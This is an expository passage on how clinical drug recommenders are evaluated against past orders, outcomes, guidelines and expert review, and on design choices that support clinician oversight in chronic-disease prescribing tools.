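Developers usually test a recommender on stored records before any clinician uses it. They hide what clinicians ordered, have the program predict it and count the matches. Chen and colleagues ran a variation of the first OrderRex test on about 26,000 Stanford admissions from 2013, after training the program on records from earlier years. They again gave it data from each patient's first four hours, then compared its top ten recommendations, out of 1,270 possible orders, with the new orders that clinicians placed in the next 24 hours.

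The result depends partly on which orders the researchers count. Chen and colleagues removed routine orders, such as vital signs and a regular diet, because a program could easily match them by suggesting them for every patient. Researchers also have to decide whether an order counts as a match if the clinician cancelled it ten minutes after placing it.

### What a match means

A match shows that the program predicted what the clinician did, not that the clinician was right. Suppose that each of 100 patients has one best drug and that clinicians chose it for 90 of them. A program that copied the clinicians perfectly would match all 100 choices, while one that always recommended the best drug would match only 90.

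A program that matches 85 of the 100 choices could be much worse than the doctors or better than them. If it copied all ten of the doctors' mistakes, it was right for 75 patients. If it picked the best drug in all ten of those cases, it was right for 95.

Some mismatches are neither mistakes nor improvements. Sae-Ang, Chairat and colleagues (2022) point out in *Drug Recommendation from Diagnosis Codes* that a doctor may leave out a suitable drug because the patient still has some at home. At Stanford, one test for respiratory viruses replaced another. A program trained on the older records would suggest the old test and get no credit, although the medical reasoning had not changed.

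A high match rate can also come from the clinician's own earlier decisions. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (*Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, 2021) trained models on 42.9 million admissions using only administrative data, such as the first day's charges. The models predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.89, close to that of published models that use the full medical record. Charges contain no test results, but they reflect how ill the clinicians thought the patient was.

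An order recommender that bases its suggestions on the first four hours of orders has the same problem. If a clinician mistakes heart failure for pneumonia and orders an antibiotic, the recommender will probably suggest the rest of the usual pneumonia orders. When the clinician then places them, the test counts each one as a success. A clinician should therefore not treat these suggestions as independent support for the diagnosis.

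### How quickly old records lose their value

Chen and colleagues trained the program on different years and compared how well each version predicted orders in 2013:

| Training records | AUROC | Share of top ten that clinicians ordered | Weighted recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 0.888 | 29.8% | 2.4% |
| 2012 | 0.922 | 36.8% | 13.4% |
| 2009–2012 | 0.919 | 35.4% | 12.2% |

Weighted recall, which favours uncommon orders, was more than five times as high with 2012 records as with 2009 records, while the AUROC was only 0.03 higher. The old records predicted routine orders fairly well but missed most of the less common ones, for which a clinician is more likely to need a suggestion. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC could easily overlook this difference.

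In a follow-up, the Stanford researchers found that one month of records from 2012 predicted 2013 orders better than twelve months from 2009. The AUROC was 0.91 against 0.88, precision was 27% against 22%, and recall was 52% against 43%. Even the program trained on 2009 records did better than the hospital's order sets, which had an AUROC of 0.81, precision of 16% and recall of 35%.

Using all the records from 2009 to 2012 was no better than using 2012 alone, unless the program gave older records less weight. The useful life of the data was short, with a half-life of about four months:

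weight = 0.5^(age in months / 4)

A year-old record counts for one eighth as much as a new one, and a three-year-old record counts for 1/512. If a hospital adds the same number of records every month, its whole archive carries about as much weight as six months of new records. This weighting keeps the list up to date but leaves very little evidence about rare conditions. For a disease that the hospital sees ten times a year, all the past records together count for about as much as five new patients.

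A single half-life is unlikely to suit every condition. Chen and colleagues compared the 2009 and 2012 rankings for each admission diagnosis on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). Chemotherapy scored 0.67, pneumonia 0.35 and joint pain 0.29. The four-month half-life comes from hospital admissions at one centre and may be too short for diabetes clinics, where doctors often renew the same prescriptions for years.

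The joint pain orders also show that better predictions are not necessarily better advice. In 2009, the orders most strongly linked to joint pain included tests of joint fluid for arthritis. By 2012, an intravenous opioid and several laxatives, which treat a side effect of opioids, had become more prominent. A program trained on the newer records would match later practice better partly because it suggested opioids, but the match rate cannot show whether the change was good for patients. Chen and colleagues note that "joint pain" covers very different admissions, from planned surgery to pain management, so the change may reflect different patients as well as different treatment.

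### Learning from doctors whose patients do well

Developers could try to avoid copying poor practice by training only on the better doctors. Another study tested this idea using hospital records from 2010 to 2013, which covered 1,822 clinicians. The researchers compared the actual and expected numbers of each clinician's patients who died within 30 days. They identified 397 clinicians with unusually low mortality and 110 with unusually high mortality. For training, they selected comparable patients: 1,046 from each of these two groups and 5,230 from clinicians of all kinds.

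The researchers compared the resulting lists with clinical guidelines for six common admission diagnoses, including pneumonia and chest pain. The program trained on all clinicians had AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.79 to 0.84 for the one trained on low-mortality clinicians and 0.65 to 0.77 for the hospital's order sets. They also tested how well each list predicted the orders for patients who did better than expected. The average AUROC was 0.91 for the program trained on all clinicians, 0.87 for the one trained on low-mortality clinicians and 0.78 for the order sets.

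The result suggests that a hospital would be unwise to discard most of its data to learn from a small group of apparent experts, but it does not prove that a program can learn as well from average doctors as from the best ones. The program trained on all clinicians had five times as many patients to learn from, which matters most for uncommon orders. The researchers describe a trade-off between selecting experts and having enough data. Low mortality is also an imperfect sign of skill, because some clinicians may have had patients who were less ill in ways the records did not capture.

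Noshad and colleagues used the opposite standard in their study of referrals to Stanford's hormone specialists, judging both their neural network and the guideline checklist by what the specialists ordered. The network had an AUROC of 0.80 and a better balance of precision and recall than the checklist.

In the six-diagnosis study, a suggestion outside the guidelines counted against the recommender, but here even a test the guidelines recommend could count as an error. The network was trained on these specialists' orders, while the checklist was never meant to predict them. The comparison shows that the network predicts the specialists' orders better than the checklist does, but not that patients would be better off with the network's list.

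Anticipating the specialist is still a reasonable aim here, because the patient could have the tests done while waiting for the appointment. The drawback is unnecessary testing. When the network found half of the specialists' orders, its precision was 37%, so a family doctor who ordered everything on the list would order about 17 tests the specialist didn't want for every 10 the specialist did. When it found only 30% of the orders, precision was 55%, or about 8 unwanted tests for every 10 wanted ones. A simple form of matrix factorisation did almost as well on these shorter lists, with 50% precision, but its precision fell to 23% when it found half of the orders.

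These figures may be somewhat optimistic because Noshad and colleagues considered only the 60 most common procedures and split records from 2008 to 2018 at random instead of by date.

### Collaborative filtering against ordinary classifiers

Sae-Ang and colleagues compared programs that used a patient's age, sex and diagnosis codes to predict which of 30 groups of drugs the doctor prescribed. They used data from 28,728 visits by 3,925 patients over 65 to primary-care and general clinics at a Thai hospital. All the patients had diabetes, hypertension or a condition that the researchers classed as cardiovascular disease.

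The researchers compared four ordinary classifiers (nearest neighbours, logistic regression, random forests and a neural network) with two forms of matrix factorisation that also used the diagnoses, and with a list of the most popular drugs. All four classifiers did better than the best collaborative filtering method, which favoured common drugs and did especially badly on uncommon ones. This agrees with Hao and Blair's earlier comparison on other medical data.

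A hybrid that combined the neural network's scores with those of the best collaborative method did best overall. On average, doctors had prescribed about 2.3 of its top five drug groups, and these covered 77% of what they prescribed. But adding collaborative filtering made the results worse for uncommon drugs. A hospital that chose the hybrid for its better average would get worse suggestions for patients who need those drugs.

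The way researchers average their results can hide this problem. The hybrid's AUROC was 0.90 when all the drug groups were pooled, but 0.75 when it was calculated for each group and then averaged. A program that gave every patient the same list, ranked by popularity, could do well on the first measure but would score only 0.5 on the second. Comparisons of recommenders should therefore include the second figure too.

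The programs in this study did not use the patient's earlier prescriptions, so collaborative filtering had to work without the treatment history that is supposed to be its main advantage. The result is therefore weak evidence against a system like the Dresden psoriasis recommender. The test may also have been too easy for every method, because many patients probably appeared in both the training and test data. Sae-Ang and colleagues assumed that none did, but the sizes of the two sets correspond to a 90–10 split of visits, and there were about seven visits per patient.

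Three physicians also reviewed the hybrid's lists for 200 visits and, on average, would have accepted 47.5% of them. The lists were longer than the real prescriptions, with 7.4 drug groups against 4.9, and the physicians objected to painkillers and diuretics that the diagnosis codes did not seem to justify. Some of these drugs may have been suitable for a complaint that nobody had coded. The physicians often disagreed with one another, so a different panel might have given a noticeably different figure.

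### Language models and the choice of standard

Several recent tests of language models still judge answers against past prescriptions. *Overview of CHIP 2025 Shared Task 2* (2025) describes a competition to predict the discharge drugs of Chinese patients with metabolic diseases. *RxEval* covers decisions during a hospital stay. The model must choose a specific drug, dose and route, and the wrong options are tailored to the patient, so general knowledge of drugs is not enough.

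*Personalized Diabetes Treatment Support Using Large Language Models* (He, Zhang and Li, 2026) compares the wording of a model's advice with the doctor's orders. The researchers trained three small language models further on diabetes records from West China Hospital and measured how many short word sequences the advice and the orders had in common. The best model's score rose from 51 to 68 out of 100. Shared wording is a poor way to judge a prescription, since "11 units once daily" and "110 units once daily" share three of their four words.

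One example is a 68-year-old man with type 2 diabetes and high blood lipids. His doctor prescribed 11 units of insulin, a diabetes tablet and atorvastatin, which lowers lipids. The model recommended the same insulin dose and the same tablet but left out atorvastatin. It is also unclear how the model arrived at 11 units, because the input contains no weight, glucose result or current prescription. The training data may have included an earlier visit by the same patient.

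Five endocrinologists also rated 300 recommendations from the three models. Average usefulness was above 4 out of 5 for each model, but 32 of the recommendations, about one in nine, were considered potentially risky by at least one endocrinologist, for example because they intensified treatment inappropriately. A hospital that saw only the average ratings would not know this.

Simple agreement with doctors can be just as misleading. *Artificial intelligence versus physician decision-making in acute heart failure* compared the recommendations of four AI systems with those of emergency physicians. ChatGPT agreed with the physicians about starting a beta-blocker in 90 of 100 cases. Cohen's kappa adjusts such figures for the agreement expected by chance:

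κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. For beta-blockers, kappa was −0.018. With 90 agreements in 100 cases, kappa can be negative only if all 90 were on the same decision, which here was almost certainly to start the drug. If so, ChatGPT and the physicians never agreed that a patient should go without a beta-blocker, so the 90% agreement is not evidence that the software can recognise a patient whom the drug might harm.

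Researchers can also use patients' outcomes as the standard. In *Retrospective comparison of ChatGPT-4 treatment recommendations with real-world physician management*, Gürses, Tezcan and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-4 the records of 100 Turkish patients with newly diagnosed hypertension. Its choice matched the cardiologist's for 80 of them. The count was strict because it treated ACE inhibitors and ARBs, two closely related types of drug, as different even when combined with the same second drug.

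A month later, blood pressure was under control in 58 of the 80 patients whose treatment matched ChatGPT's choice (72.5%) and in 8 of the other 20 (40%). Those 20 all took what the cardiologist prescribed, so nobody knows whether they would have done better on ChatGPT's choice. The difference may arise because software and doctors agree more often about straightforward patients, whose blood pressure is easier to control. Gürses and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, initial blood pressure and diabetes, and still describe the result as an association.

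*Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' advice with doctors' decisions and with survival in 13,614 Korean patients with liver cancer. A sample that large reduces the role of chance, but the records still show each patient's outcome only under the treatment they received.

Guidelines provide a standard that does not depend on what doctors did. In *T2D-Bench*, Farahani, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 type 2 diabetes cases and used software to check whether each answer met explicit requirements for evidence. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, failed in 33% and 35% of cases. An answer could fail because it did not justify a claim about lifestyle and blood glucose, so these figures don't measure how often the models gave dangerous advice. The cases were also invented, and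 real records are usually messier.

Expert review of each patient's record is slower but can identify treatment the patient should have received but did not. *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards* (2026) used this method for 2,480 hospital patients who became seriously ill. Reviewers read each record, including what happened later, and listed the treatments that were, or would have been, lifesaving. The researchers trained models on patients from three health systems and tested them on 622 patients from a fourth. Average AUROCs ranged from 0.66 for anticoagulants to 0.87 for drugs that control heart rhythm.

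The study also tested the models on patients who were not yet receiving the treatment in question. A suggestion could make the most difference for these patients, but the models usually performed slightly worse on them. For anticoagulants, the AUROC fell to 0.59. Of 49 patients who needed drugs to support their circulation, only 4 had received them in the 48 hours before the warning. A prompt could have helped many of the others, but the AUROC for these drugs was only 0.67.

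Even this standard is not fully independent of past practice. The reviewers knew how each case had turned out, and most patients eventually received the treatments that the reviewers listed. For antimicrobials, 295 out of 300 patients did.

### What a hospital can learn before clinicians see the model

An offline test is a good way to reject a weak recommender. A hospital can run the software on its own latest records, which the developers did not use for training, and compare its recommendations with those from a list of common orders or a table of counts. If the software does no better, there is little reason to show it to clinicians. The hospital should also check the results separately for uncommon drugs and for patients who had not yet started the treatment.

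To find out whether the recommendations are better than current practice, the hospital can ask experts to review the mismatches. In the earlier example, the program and the doctors agreed on 85 of 100 patients, so only the other 15 can show which did better. The experts should see both choices without knowing which came from the program. If they prefer the program's choice for 10 of the 15, the hospital has some reason to go further, although experts can be wrong too.

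Safety needs to be measured separately from accuracy. *Do recommender systems function in the health domain* (Su, Guan and colleagues, 2020) calls safety the first consideration for health recommenders, yet of the 38 studies in its table, 23 measure accuracy and none measures safety. A hospital could count suggestions that conflict with a patient's recorded allergies or kidney function, without having to decide which drug was best.

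These tests don't measure clinician oversight, because no clinician had the chance to accept or refuse the advice. Better software could make oversight harder, since its remaining mistakes may be rarer and look more like ordinary practice. If all 32 recommendations that worried the endocrinologists were wrong, clinicians who caught 90% of them would let about 3 reach patients, and clinicians who caught half would let 16 through. A test on past records can estimate how many recommendations are wrong, but the hospital has to observe clinicians using the software to find out how many they would catch.

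## Design studies of guided recommendation in chronic disease

A clinician has several chances to catch a bad suggestion between seeing a list of drugs and signing a prescription. A hypothetical visit shows where those chances arise. The patient is a 72-year-old man with type 2 diabetes and heart failure in which the heart pumps too weakly. His eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood, is 38, compared with about 90 or more in a healthy young adult. His doctor has reduced his metformin dose because of his kidneys, and his HbA1c is 8.3%. He lives alone, worries about low blood sugar at night, dislikes injections and pays part of the cost of his medicines.

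His clinician opens a recommender that ranks classes of drug by how much each would lower his HbA1c in a year. The figures are invented:

| Drug class | Fall in HbA1c (percentage points) | Form | Often causes low blood sugar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLP-1 receptor agonist | 1.3 | Injection | No |
| Long-acting insulin | 1.2 | Injection | Yes |
| Sulfonylurea | 1.0 | Tablet | Yes |
| Thiazolidinedione | 0.9 | Tablet | No |
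| DPP-4 inhibitor | 0.5 | Tablet | No |
| SGLT2 inhibitor | 0.3 | Tablet | No |

The SGLT2 inhibitor ranks last because this class lowers glucose by making the kidneys pass it into the urine, and the patient's kidneys filter poorly. But the American Diabetes Association's recent standards recommend an SGLT2 inhibitor for people with type 2 diabetes and heart failure, whatever their HbA1c. Even if every prediction in the table were accurate, a clinician who chose the first drug on the list would miss the one recommended for his heart failure.

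Researchers have built prototypes for different parts of such a visit, some of them for other diseases. They tested most of these prototypes on invented patients or not at all.

### Advice before or after the clinician decides

Software can advise clinicians before they choose a drug or comment on their choice afterwards. ASTI, a French system that applies prescribing guidelines in general practice, can do both. In *Design Factors for Success or Failure of Guideline-Based Decision Support Systems*, Bouaud, Séroussi and colleagues (2006) describe a critiquing mode that works as a reminder and an on-demand mode that the physician has to open. They expect reminders to suit simple cases, where physicians think they already know what to prescribe. They expect on-demand help to work better in complex cases, which are common in chronic disease, because it leaves physicians room to interpret the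 patient's condition. A preliminary test with 10 general practitioners tended to support this.

A later version, ASTI 3, covers five guidelines on cardiovascular risk. According to *How to translate therapeutic recommendations in clinical practice guidelines into rules*, the system's critiquing module writes a short text explaining why the physician should not prescribe the treatment. If the clinician in the example prescribed a thiazolidinedione, the module could display a warning that the drug makes heart failure worse. Critiquing helps oversight in one respect, because the clinician has to form a view before seeing the software's and can't simply accept the top recommendation.

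A critique appears only when a rule detects a fault, so the system might accept a sulfonylurea without telling the clinician that an SGLT2 inhibitor was the better choice. On-demand advice shows the alternatives, but only if the clinician sees a need to ask. Using both is probably justified for a patient with three interacting diseases, with the system listing options first and then automatically checking the final prescription.

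### Options or instructions

The wording above a list of recommendations may affect what clinicians do with it. Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*, interviewed three doctors and four nurses from an intensive care unit in Bristol. Participants thought colleagues would more readily accept a recommendation worded as "options available to you" than as "you should do this". One doctor was uncomfortable with software recommending any action and preferred to see the data and decide. Another said a system that repeatedly labelled a patient fit to leave would earn less trust than one that listed the factors in favour.

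These are opinions from two group interviews of about 35 minutes, with no consultants present, and intensive care differs a good deal from a diabetes clinic. Nobody compared the two wordings in practice. The participants were also talking about uptake, and wording that makes clinicians more willing to accept advice could make them more willing to accept bad advice too. The better argument for "options" is that it accurately describes the software's output, which is a ranking and not a decision.

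A list can narrow a clinician's thinking even when the wording is mild. One of the Bristol doctors worried about considering only the three options shown and missing a fourth. For the man with heart failure, the missing option might be to leave his diabetes drugs unchanged and accept an HbA1c of 8.3%, or to ask a heart failure specialist first. The list should therefore include "no change" and "something else", although neither has a predicted score.

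Some recommenders leave options out by design. *A pharmaceutical therapy recommender system enabling shared decision-making* (Gräßer, Tesch and colleagues, 2021) extended the Dresden psoriasis recommender to 22 treatments and 1,242 consultations. Like the earlier version, it gives no score to treatments that no similar patient has had. Among the matching methods compared, cosine similarity agreed best with the treatments that doctors had chosen successfully, partly because its lists covered fewer treatments, but it was comparatively poor at predicting how well treatments would work. Developers who chose a method for its agreement with doctors could therefore end up with the one that leaves out the most treatments.

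### Removing a drug or marking it

After the first ranking, safety rules can hide drugs the patient should not take or leave them visible with a warning. Thiazolidinediones make the body retain fluid, so a rule should take them off this man's list.

Gräßer and colleagues give the physician both possibilities. Their prototype shows each treatment as a bar whose height is the predicted result. A red bar means that the patient must not have the treatment, a yellow bar means that there is a reason for caution, and a grey bar means that the patient has already tried it and stopped. Clicking on a bar opens its costs and the specific objection, taken from the German psoriasis guideline and drug directories. There are four kinds of objection:

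- regulators have not approved the drug for this diagnosis;
- another illness, or a circumstance such as pregnancy, rules it out;
- it interacts with another of the patient's drugs;
- the guideline says to try something else first.

The physician can filter out the affected drugs instead of colouring them, and can decide which kinds of objection count. Hiding a drug prevents an accidental order, but it also hides any mistake in the rule or the record. For example, if someone had entered a heart failure diagnosis in the wrong patient's file, a clinician could spot the error from a red bar labelled "heart failure", but would see nothing to question if the drug were hidden. The fourth kind of objection, that a drug departs from the guideline's usual sequence, is much weaker than the others. That sequence may not suit a patient with several diseases, so departing from it is a poor reason on its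 own to hide a drug.

A physician who turns off interaction warnings to simplify the display for one patient may forget to turn them back on for the next, so the filter settings should probably reset between patients. Gräßer and colleagues did not test the exclusion rules, and they say the whole system still needs a clinical study of its usability and benefits.

*Developing a User-Centered Digital Clinical Decision Support App for Evidence-Based Medication Recommendations* (Larsen, Akindele and colleagues, 2022) describes a prototype for type 2 diabetes that also shows the less suitable drugs. The left of the screen shows facts about the patient. The right shows the current diabetes drugs, the recommendations, and a table that separates drugs the American Diabetes Association's guidelines support from those they don't. Clinicians can order from either part of the table. All the researchers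 worked for Optum or its parent company, UnitedHealth Group, and planned to turn the prototype into a working product.

They revised it over eight rounds of testing with 51 prescribers, whose comments were mostly about what they needed in order to check the advice. One, looking at a kidney result, objected, "I'm the one with the medical degree, not the computer", and wanted to know where the finding came from. Another asked for allergies to be more prominent. A third said an explanation might produce "a little more trust".

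The prototype followed the 2020 standards, and the date matters because of the man's kidney function. At the start of 2020, the US labels of most SGLT2 inhibitors advised against starting them at an eGFR as low as 38, but the association's recent standards support starting one at an eGFR as low as 20. Software that correctly applied the old limits could mark the drug as unsuitable, although it is now the recommended choice for his heart. Clinicians can check for this only if the screen shows the date of each rule along with the reason.

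### Entering goals and limits

With the thiazolidinedione gone, the clinician asks the patient what matters to him. He wants to avoid low blood sugar and would rather have tablets. Guidelines recommend SGLT2 inhibitors for both his heart failure and his kidney disease, and certain GLP-1 drugs for his kidney disease. An invented formula can put all of this into one ranking:

score = fall in HbA1c + *w* × (number of these two diseases for which guidelines recommend the drug) − 1 if it often causes low blood sugar − 0.5 if it is an injection

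With *w* = 1, the scores are:

- SGLT2 inhibitor: 0.3 + 2 = 2.3
- GLP-1 receptor agonist: 1.3 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.8
- DPP-4 inhibitor: 0.5
- sulfonylurea: 1.0 − 1 = 0
- long-acting insulin: 1.2 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.3

The SGLT2 inhibitor has moved from last place to first, but if *w* is below 0.5, the GLP-1 drug comes first. The patient's record doesn't contain the right value of *w*, which is how much protection for the heart and kidneys is worth compared with a lower HbA1c, so the clinician should be able to see and change it. If a small change reverses the order, the software could show the two drugs as tied and leave the clinician and patient to discuss the choice.

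Gräßer and colleagues incorporate a patient's priorities without using a formula. If the patient cares most about side effects, the physician selects "no adverse effects", and each bar changes to show the share of similar patients who had none. This is easier to understand than a weighted score. But the display shows only one goal at a time, so the physician and patient still have to balance side effects against other goals.

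A limit has a stronger effect than a goal because it removes a drug rather than lowering its score. Suppose the man can pay $60 a month and his insurance brings the price of every drug on the list below that amount. If the software used list prices instead, the limit might leave only the sulfonylurea and an older insulin, the two drugs most likely to cause the low blood sugar he fears. One of the prescribers who tested the Optum prototype similarly said that a price is useful only if it reflects the patient's own insurance.

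Clinicians can also enter a patient's details incorrectly. *Role of physicians’ reactance in e-iatrogenesis* reports on 136 French general practitioners who prescribed for an invented patient with high blood pressure, first on their own and then with ASTI's on-demand mode, which required them to describe the patient by working through the guideline on screen. The share of prescriptions that followed best practice rose from 69.1% to 80.9%. When the physician described the patient correctly, it reached 92.9%.

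The difference between 80.9% and 92.9% suggests that entry errors worsened the results considerably, although physicians who described the patient correctly may have been more careful in general. Some of the overall improvement may also come from seeing the same case twice. As a simple safeguard, the system could repeat the description in one line above the list, such as "heart failure, eGFR 38, avoid low blood sugar, prefers tablets". The clinician could then notice a wrong entry before reading any recommendation.

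Fitting this conversation into an appointment takes some design work. In *Guiding Glucose Management Discussions Among Adults With Type 2 Diabetes*, Kunstler, Furler and colleagues (2020) used co-design to develop GlycASSIST, a prototype inside the record system that Australian general practitioners use. Patients' goals may also be more specific than anything in the database. A surgeon in the shoulder study described below said that many older women with a broken shoulder want to put on a bra or comb their hair, while the software shows a score for range of motion. The man with diabetes is worried about low blood sugar at night when he is alone, and an average risk for the whole day does not quite address that worry.

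### Inspecting similar patients

Before choosing a treatment, the clinician may want to know which patients' results produced the ranking. The Dresden prototype selects similar patients and summarises their results on a chosen treatment in pie charts and tables. The versions that learned which characteristics matter most predicted results best and needed only small groups of similar patients. Gräßer and colleagues hope to let physicians open these patients' records directly, which is realistic for a small group but not for the 100 similar patients used in the earlier system.

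*Human-centered design of a health recommender system for orthopaedic shoulder treatment* (2025) describes I-C-IT, a prototype for treating fractures of the upper arm bone near the shoulder. The surgeon decides which patients count as similar by setting filters such as age, type of fracture, diabetes, dementia and whether the patient lives independently. The screen then shows which treatments the matching patients had, how they rated their recovery, and what further care they needed within a year. The prototype deals with an injury and not a chronic disease, but its design would also suit diabetes.

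To choose the filters, the researchers collected 45 candidate factors from published studies, examined 953 patients' records to see which ones were related to the choice of treatment, observed two surgeons during 42 visits, and reduced the list to 14 factors with surgeons' advice. Surgeons control the filters because they know from experience which differences between patients matter. They can also see exactly why a past patient counts as similar, which is rarely possible with a learned measure of similarity.

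Letting surgeons control the filters has two drawbacks. First, each filter leaves fewer patients to compare. The prototype held simulated data for 2,000 people, so five filters that each halved the group would leave about 62, or 31 on each of two treatments. In groups that small, a difference of 20 percentage points in success rates could easily be due to chance. Second, a surgeon who already prefers an operation can keep changing the filters until it looks better. Software could reduce this second problem by showing how the result changes when the surgeon removes any one filter, although this would not correct for confounding by indication.

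Ten shoulder surgeons tried I-C-IT and gave it an average of 88.75 on the System Usability Scale, a 10-statement questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. The average across all kinds of products is about 68. Nine surgeons agreed that it would help them make informed decisions with patients. The surgeons belonged to the same research network as the developers and had worked with them before, which may have made their ratings more generous. No patients took part, although the developers intend the charts partly for patients and plan to ask for their views next.

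High usability is weak evidence of effective oversight. The questionnaire includes the statement "I felt very confident using the system", and a clear, attractive screen could make users feel confident even when it shows the wrong drug.

### Choosing, changing or refusing

The clinician chooses the SGLT2 inhibitor. The man also takes a diuretic for his heart, and since both drugs make him urinate more, the clinician lowers the diuretic dose at the same time. A screen with only "accept" and "decline" doesn't allow for this kind of change, so the clinician would have to accept the suggestion and then remember to change the other prescription elsewhere. Each switch between systems is a chance to forget something. One prescriber who tested the Optum prototype was surprised that it sent users back to the ordinary record system to finish the order.

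Larsen and colleagues tested whether their prototype changed what clinicians ordered. They randomly assigned 43 people (21 physicians and 22 nurses, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists) to two groups. Each person ordered diabetes drugs for two sets of eight invented patients. One group used an imitation of an ordinary electronic record for the first set and the prototype for the second, while the other group used the prototype for both. Everyone could consult the guidelines online.

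| Group | Orders that followed the guidelines, first set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary record, then prototype | 72.0% | 96.2% |
| Prototype both times | 92.6% | 91.5% |

For the first set, the difference is between one and two patients in eight, and the random assignment makes it fairly convincing. However, the researchers scored the orders only on whether they followed the guidelines, and the prototype labelled each drug as supported or not supported by those same guidelines. A clinician who always followed the labels would have scored 100%, while one who departed from them for a good reason, such as the patient's fear of injections, would have lost marks. The result shows that clinicians can find and follow the guideline more easily with the prototype, but not that they would notice when its advice was wrong.

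In the ASTI test, 26 of the 136 general practitioners still prescribed something other than best practice after using the system. The researchers attributed 7 of these prescriptions to errors of commission (acting on wrong advice) and 19 to reactance (resisting advice because it feels like pressure). If that classification is right, rejecting good advice was more common in this test than following wrong advice. That would also be a reason to take the Bristol clinicians' preference for options seriously, because instructions seem more likely to provoke resistance.

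A different way to divide the work is to let the clinician set boundaries first. Zhu, Qiu and Zhou (2026), in *Optimizing Real-Time Oxytocin Administration to Prevent Postpartum Hemorrhage*, propose this for oxytocin, a drug that strengthens contractions during labour and helps prevent heavy bleeding after birth. It works in three steps:

- The physician sets an acceptable range of doses for a short period, and a threshold within it.
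- The software recommends the part of the range below the threshold, or the part at or above it, as the woman's condition changes.
- The physician picks the exact dose from that part.

For example, if the range is 2 to 10 units and the threshold is 4, the software might recommend the upper part and the physician might choose 6. The software cannot recommend 12, even with a high-confidence prediction. If the physician has no medical reason for a particular threshold, Zhu and colleagues suggest using the middle of the range. When the period ends, the physician sets a new range.

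A clinic could use the same arrangement for insulin. The physician might allow 10 to 20 units, and the software would recommend the upper or lower half of that range. This protects patients from extreme recommendations, but not from a range that the physician has set badly. The software's advice is also too coarse to help the physician choose an exact dose.

Zhu and colleagues estimate that their dosing policy would reduce average blood loss from 321 mL to between 115 and 150 mL. This is a large improvement for a change in dosing. The estimate comes from reanalysing past births and depends on the usual assumption that no unrecorded factor affected both the dose and the bleeding. It also covers only the software's choice between the two parts of the dose range and does not account for how physicians would use the software.

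### Recording the reason and learning from it

A clinician might pass over a recommended GLP-1 drug because the patient dislikes injections. ATHENA-HTN, a decision support system for high blood pressure, lets clinicians record such reasons. They can tick reasons for not following a drug recommendation on a checklist beside it, which has up to eight choices, and write comments in a separate box. Ticking is quicker and makes reasons easy to count. The comments can reveal problems that the checklist's designers did not think of, and researchers have used them to look for faults in the system after its introduction.

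What the developers should do with a reason depends on what it is about:

- "Patient declines injections" is about this patient. The software should remember it at his next visit but leave the drug's predicted effect alone.
- "Heart failure diagnosis is wrong" is about the record, and somebody needs to correct it.
- "Drug not advised at this eGFR" may mean that a rule is out of date, or that the clinician is. An expert should check before anything changes.

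A program that treated all three simply as votes against the recommended drug would learn the wrong lesson from each.

The idea that software should keep learning from its users is often called "doctor in the loop". Gräßer and colleagues plan a fairly direct version, in which the physician records at every visit how well the current treatment has worked, and the program adds this result to the data it uses for later predictions. The developers of I-C-IT would go further and use surgeons' searches to train a program that sets the filters automatically. This would save time, but the software would again make the choice that the design had given to the surgeon.

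In *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) at the company Altitude propose learning two things from clinicians' overrides. The first is each clinician's "capability", so that the program can give more weight to the past decisions of better clinicians. In their simulation of type 2 diabetes, this program scored 15 percentage points higher on a measure of disease control than both the simulated clinicians and a program that weighted all clinicians equally. The company's researchers designed the simulated patients, so the result mainly shows that the method can work if capability is known with reasonable accuracy. Capability is harder to measure in a real clinic. If agreement with the software counted as a sign of capability, for instance, clinicians who refused bad advice would lose influence over the next version.

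The second is "execution intensity", which combines a clinic's ability to carry out an action with the clinician's willingness to do so. If the clinic can deliver a treatment 90% of the time and the clinician is willing 30% of the time, execution intensity is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The program uses it to limit the actions it can choose. This is sensible, since advice that nobody will carry out does not help the patient. But a clinician who had refused SGLT2 inhibitors for years out of habit might then stop seeing them on the list, and would lose the prompt that could have changed the habit. The clinician's screen should therefore show any option that the program has dropped because the clinician was unwilling to use it.

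None of these proposals has shown that a recommender gives safer advice after learning from users' refusals. Until one does, it seems wiser for people to review users' reasons for refusing and decide what to change than for a program to retrain on those reasons automatically.

### Setting a follow-up date

The last decision of the visit is when to check whether the treatment is working. Singh and colleagues propose software that detects "stalls", in which a patient fails to improve within the expected time. They suggest 8 weeks as a starting point for high blood pressure and 16 weeks for type 2 diabetes while a doctor is increasing metformin. A separate rule covers patients who reach their target and later lose control of their condition. When a patient stalls, the software would automatically arrange calls and appointments and send the treatment decision to a clinician as a higher-priority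 case.

Such a rule could work badly for the man in the example. His SGLT2 inhibitor should lower his HbA1c from 8.3% to only about 8.0%, still far above the 7.0% that Singh and colleagues use as the standard target. The software would report a stall and prompt the clinician to intensify treatment, even if the drug was helping his heart as the clinician intended. Singh and colleagues allow a different target for frail patients and those at risk of low blood sugar. They also accept that no single number shows whether heart failure is controlled, and would aim instead for the patient to be on all the recommended drugs at full dose. To apply these exceptions, the software needs the clinician's reason for prescribing the drug, so the order should include it.

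The clinician books a check of blood pressure and kidney function in a few weeks and an HbA1c test in three months. A missing result matters too. Singh and colleagues include tracking follow-through, and escalating when an expected action has not happened, among the tasks for software. This is one of the less controversial uses of automation in chronic care, because forgetting a blood test rarely reflects anyone's judgement. The alert should go to a named person and distinguish a test the patient missed from a result that has not reached the clinic.

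### When nobody answers

Most chronic disease care happens between appointments, when the clinician is not looking at the patient's file. Singh and colleagues divide the work into clinical actions, such as starting a drug or ordering a blood test, and operational ones, such as booking an appointment or calling the patient. They propose letting software act alone where this is safe and sending risky or uncertain decisions to a clinician.

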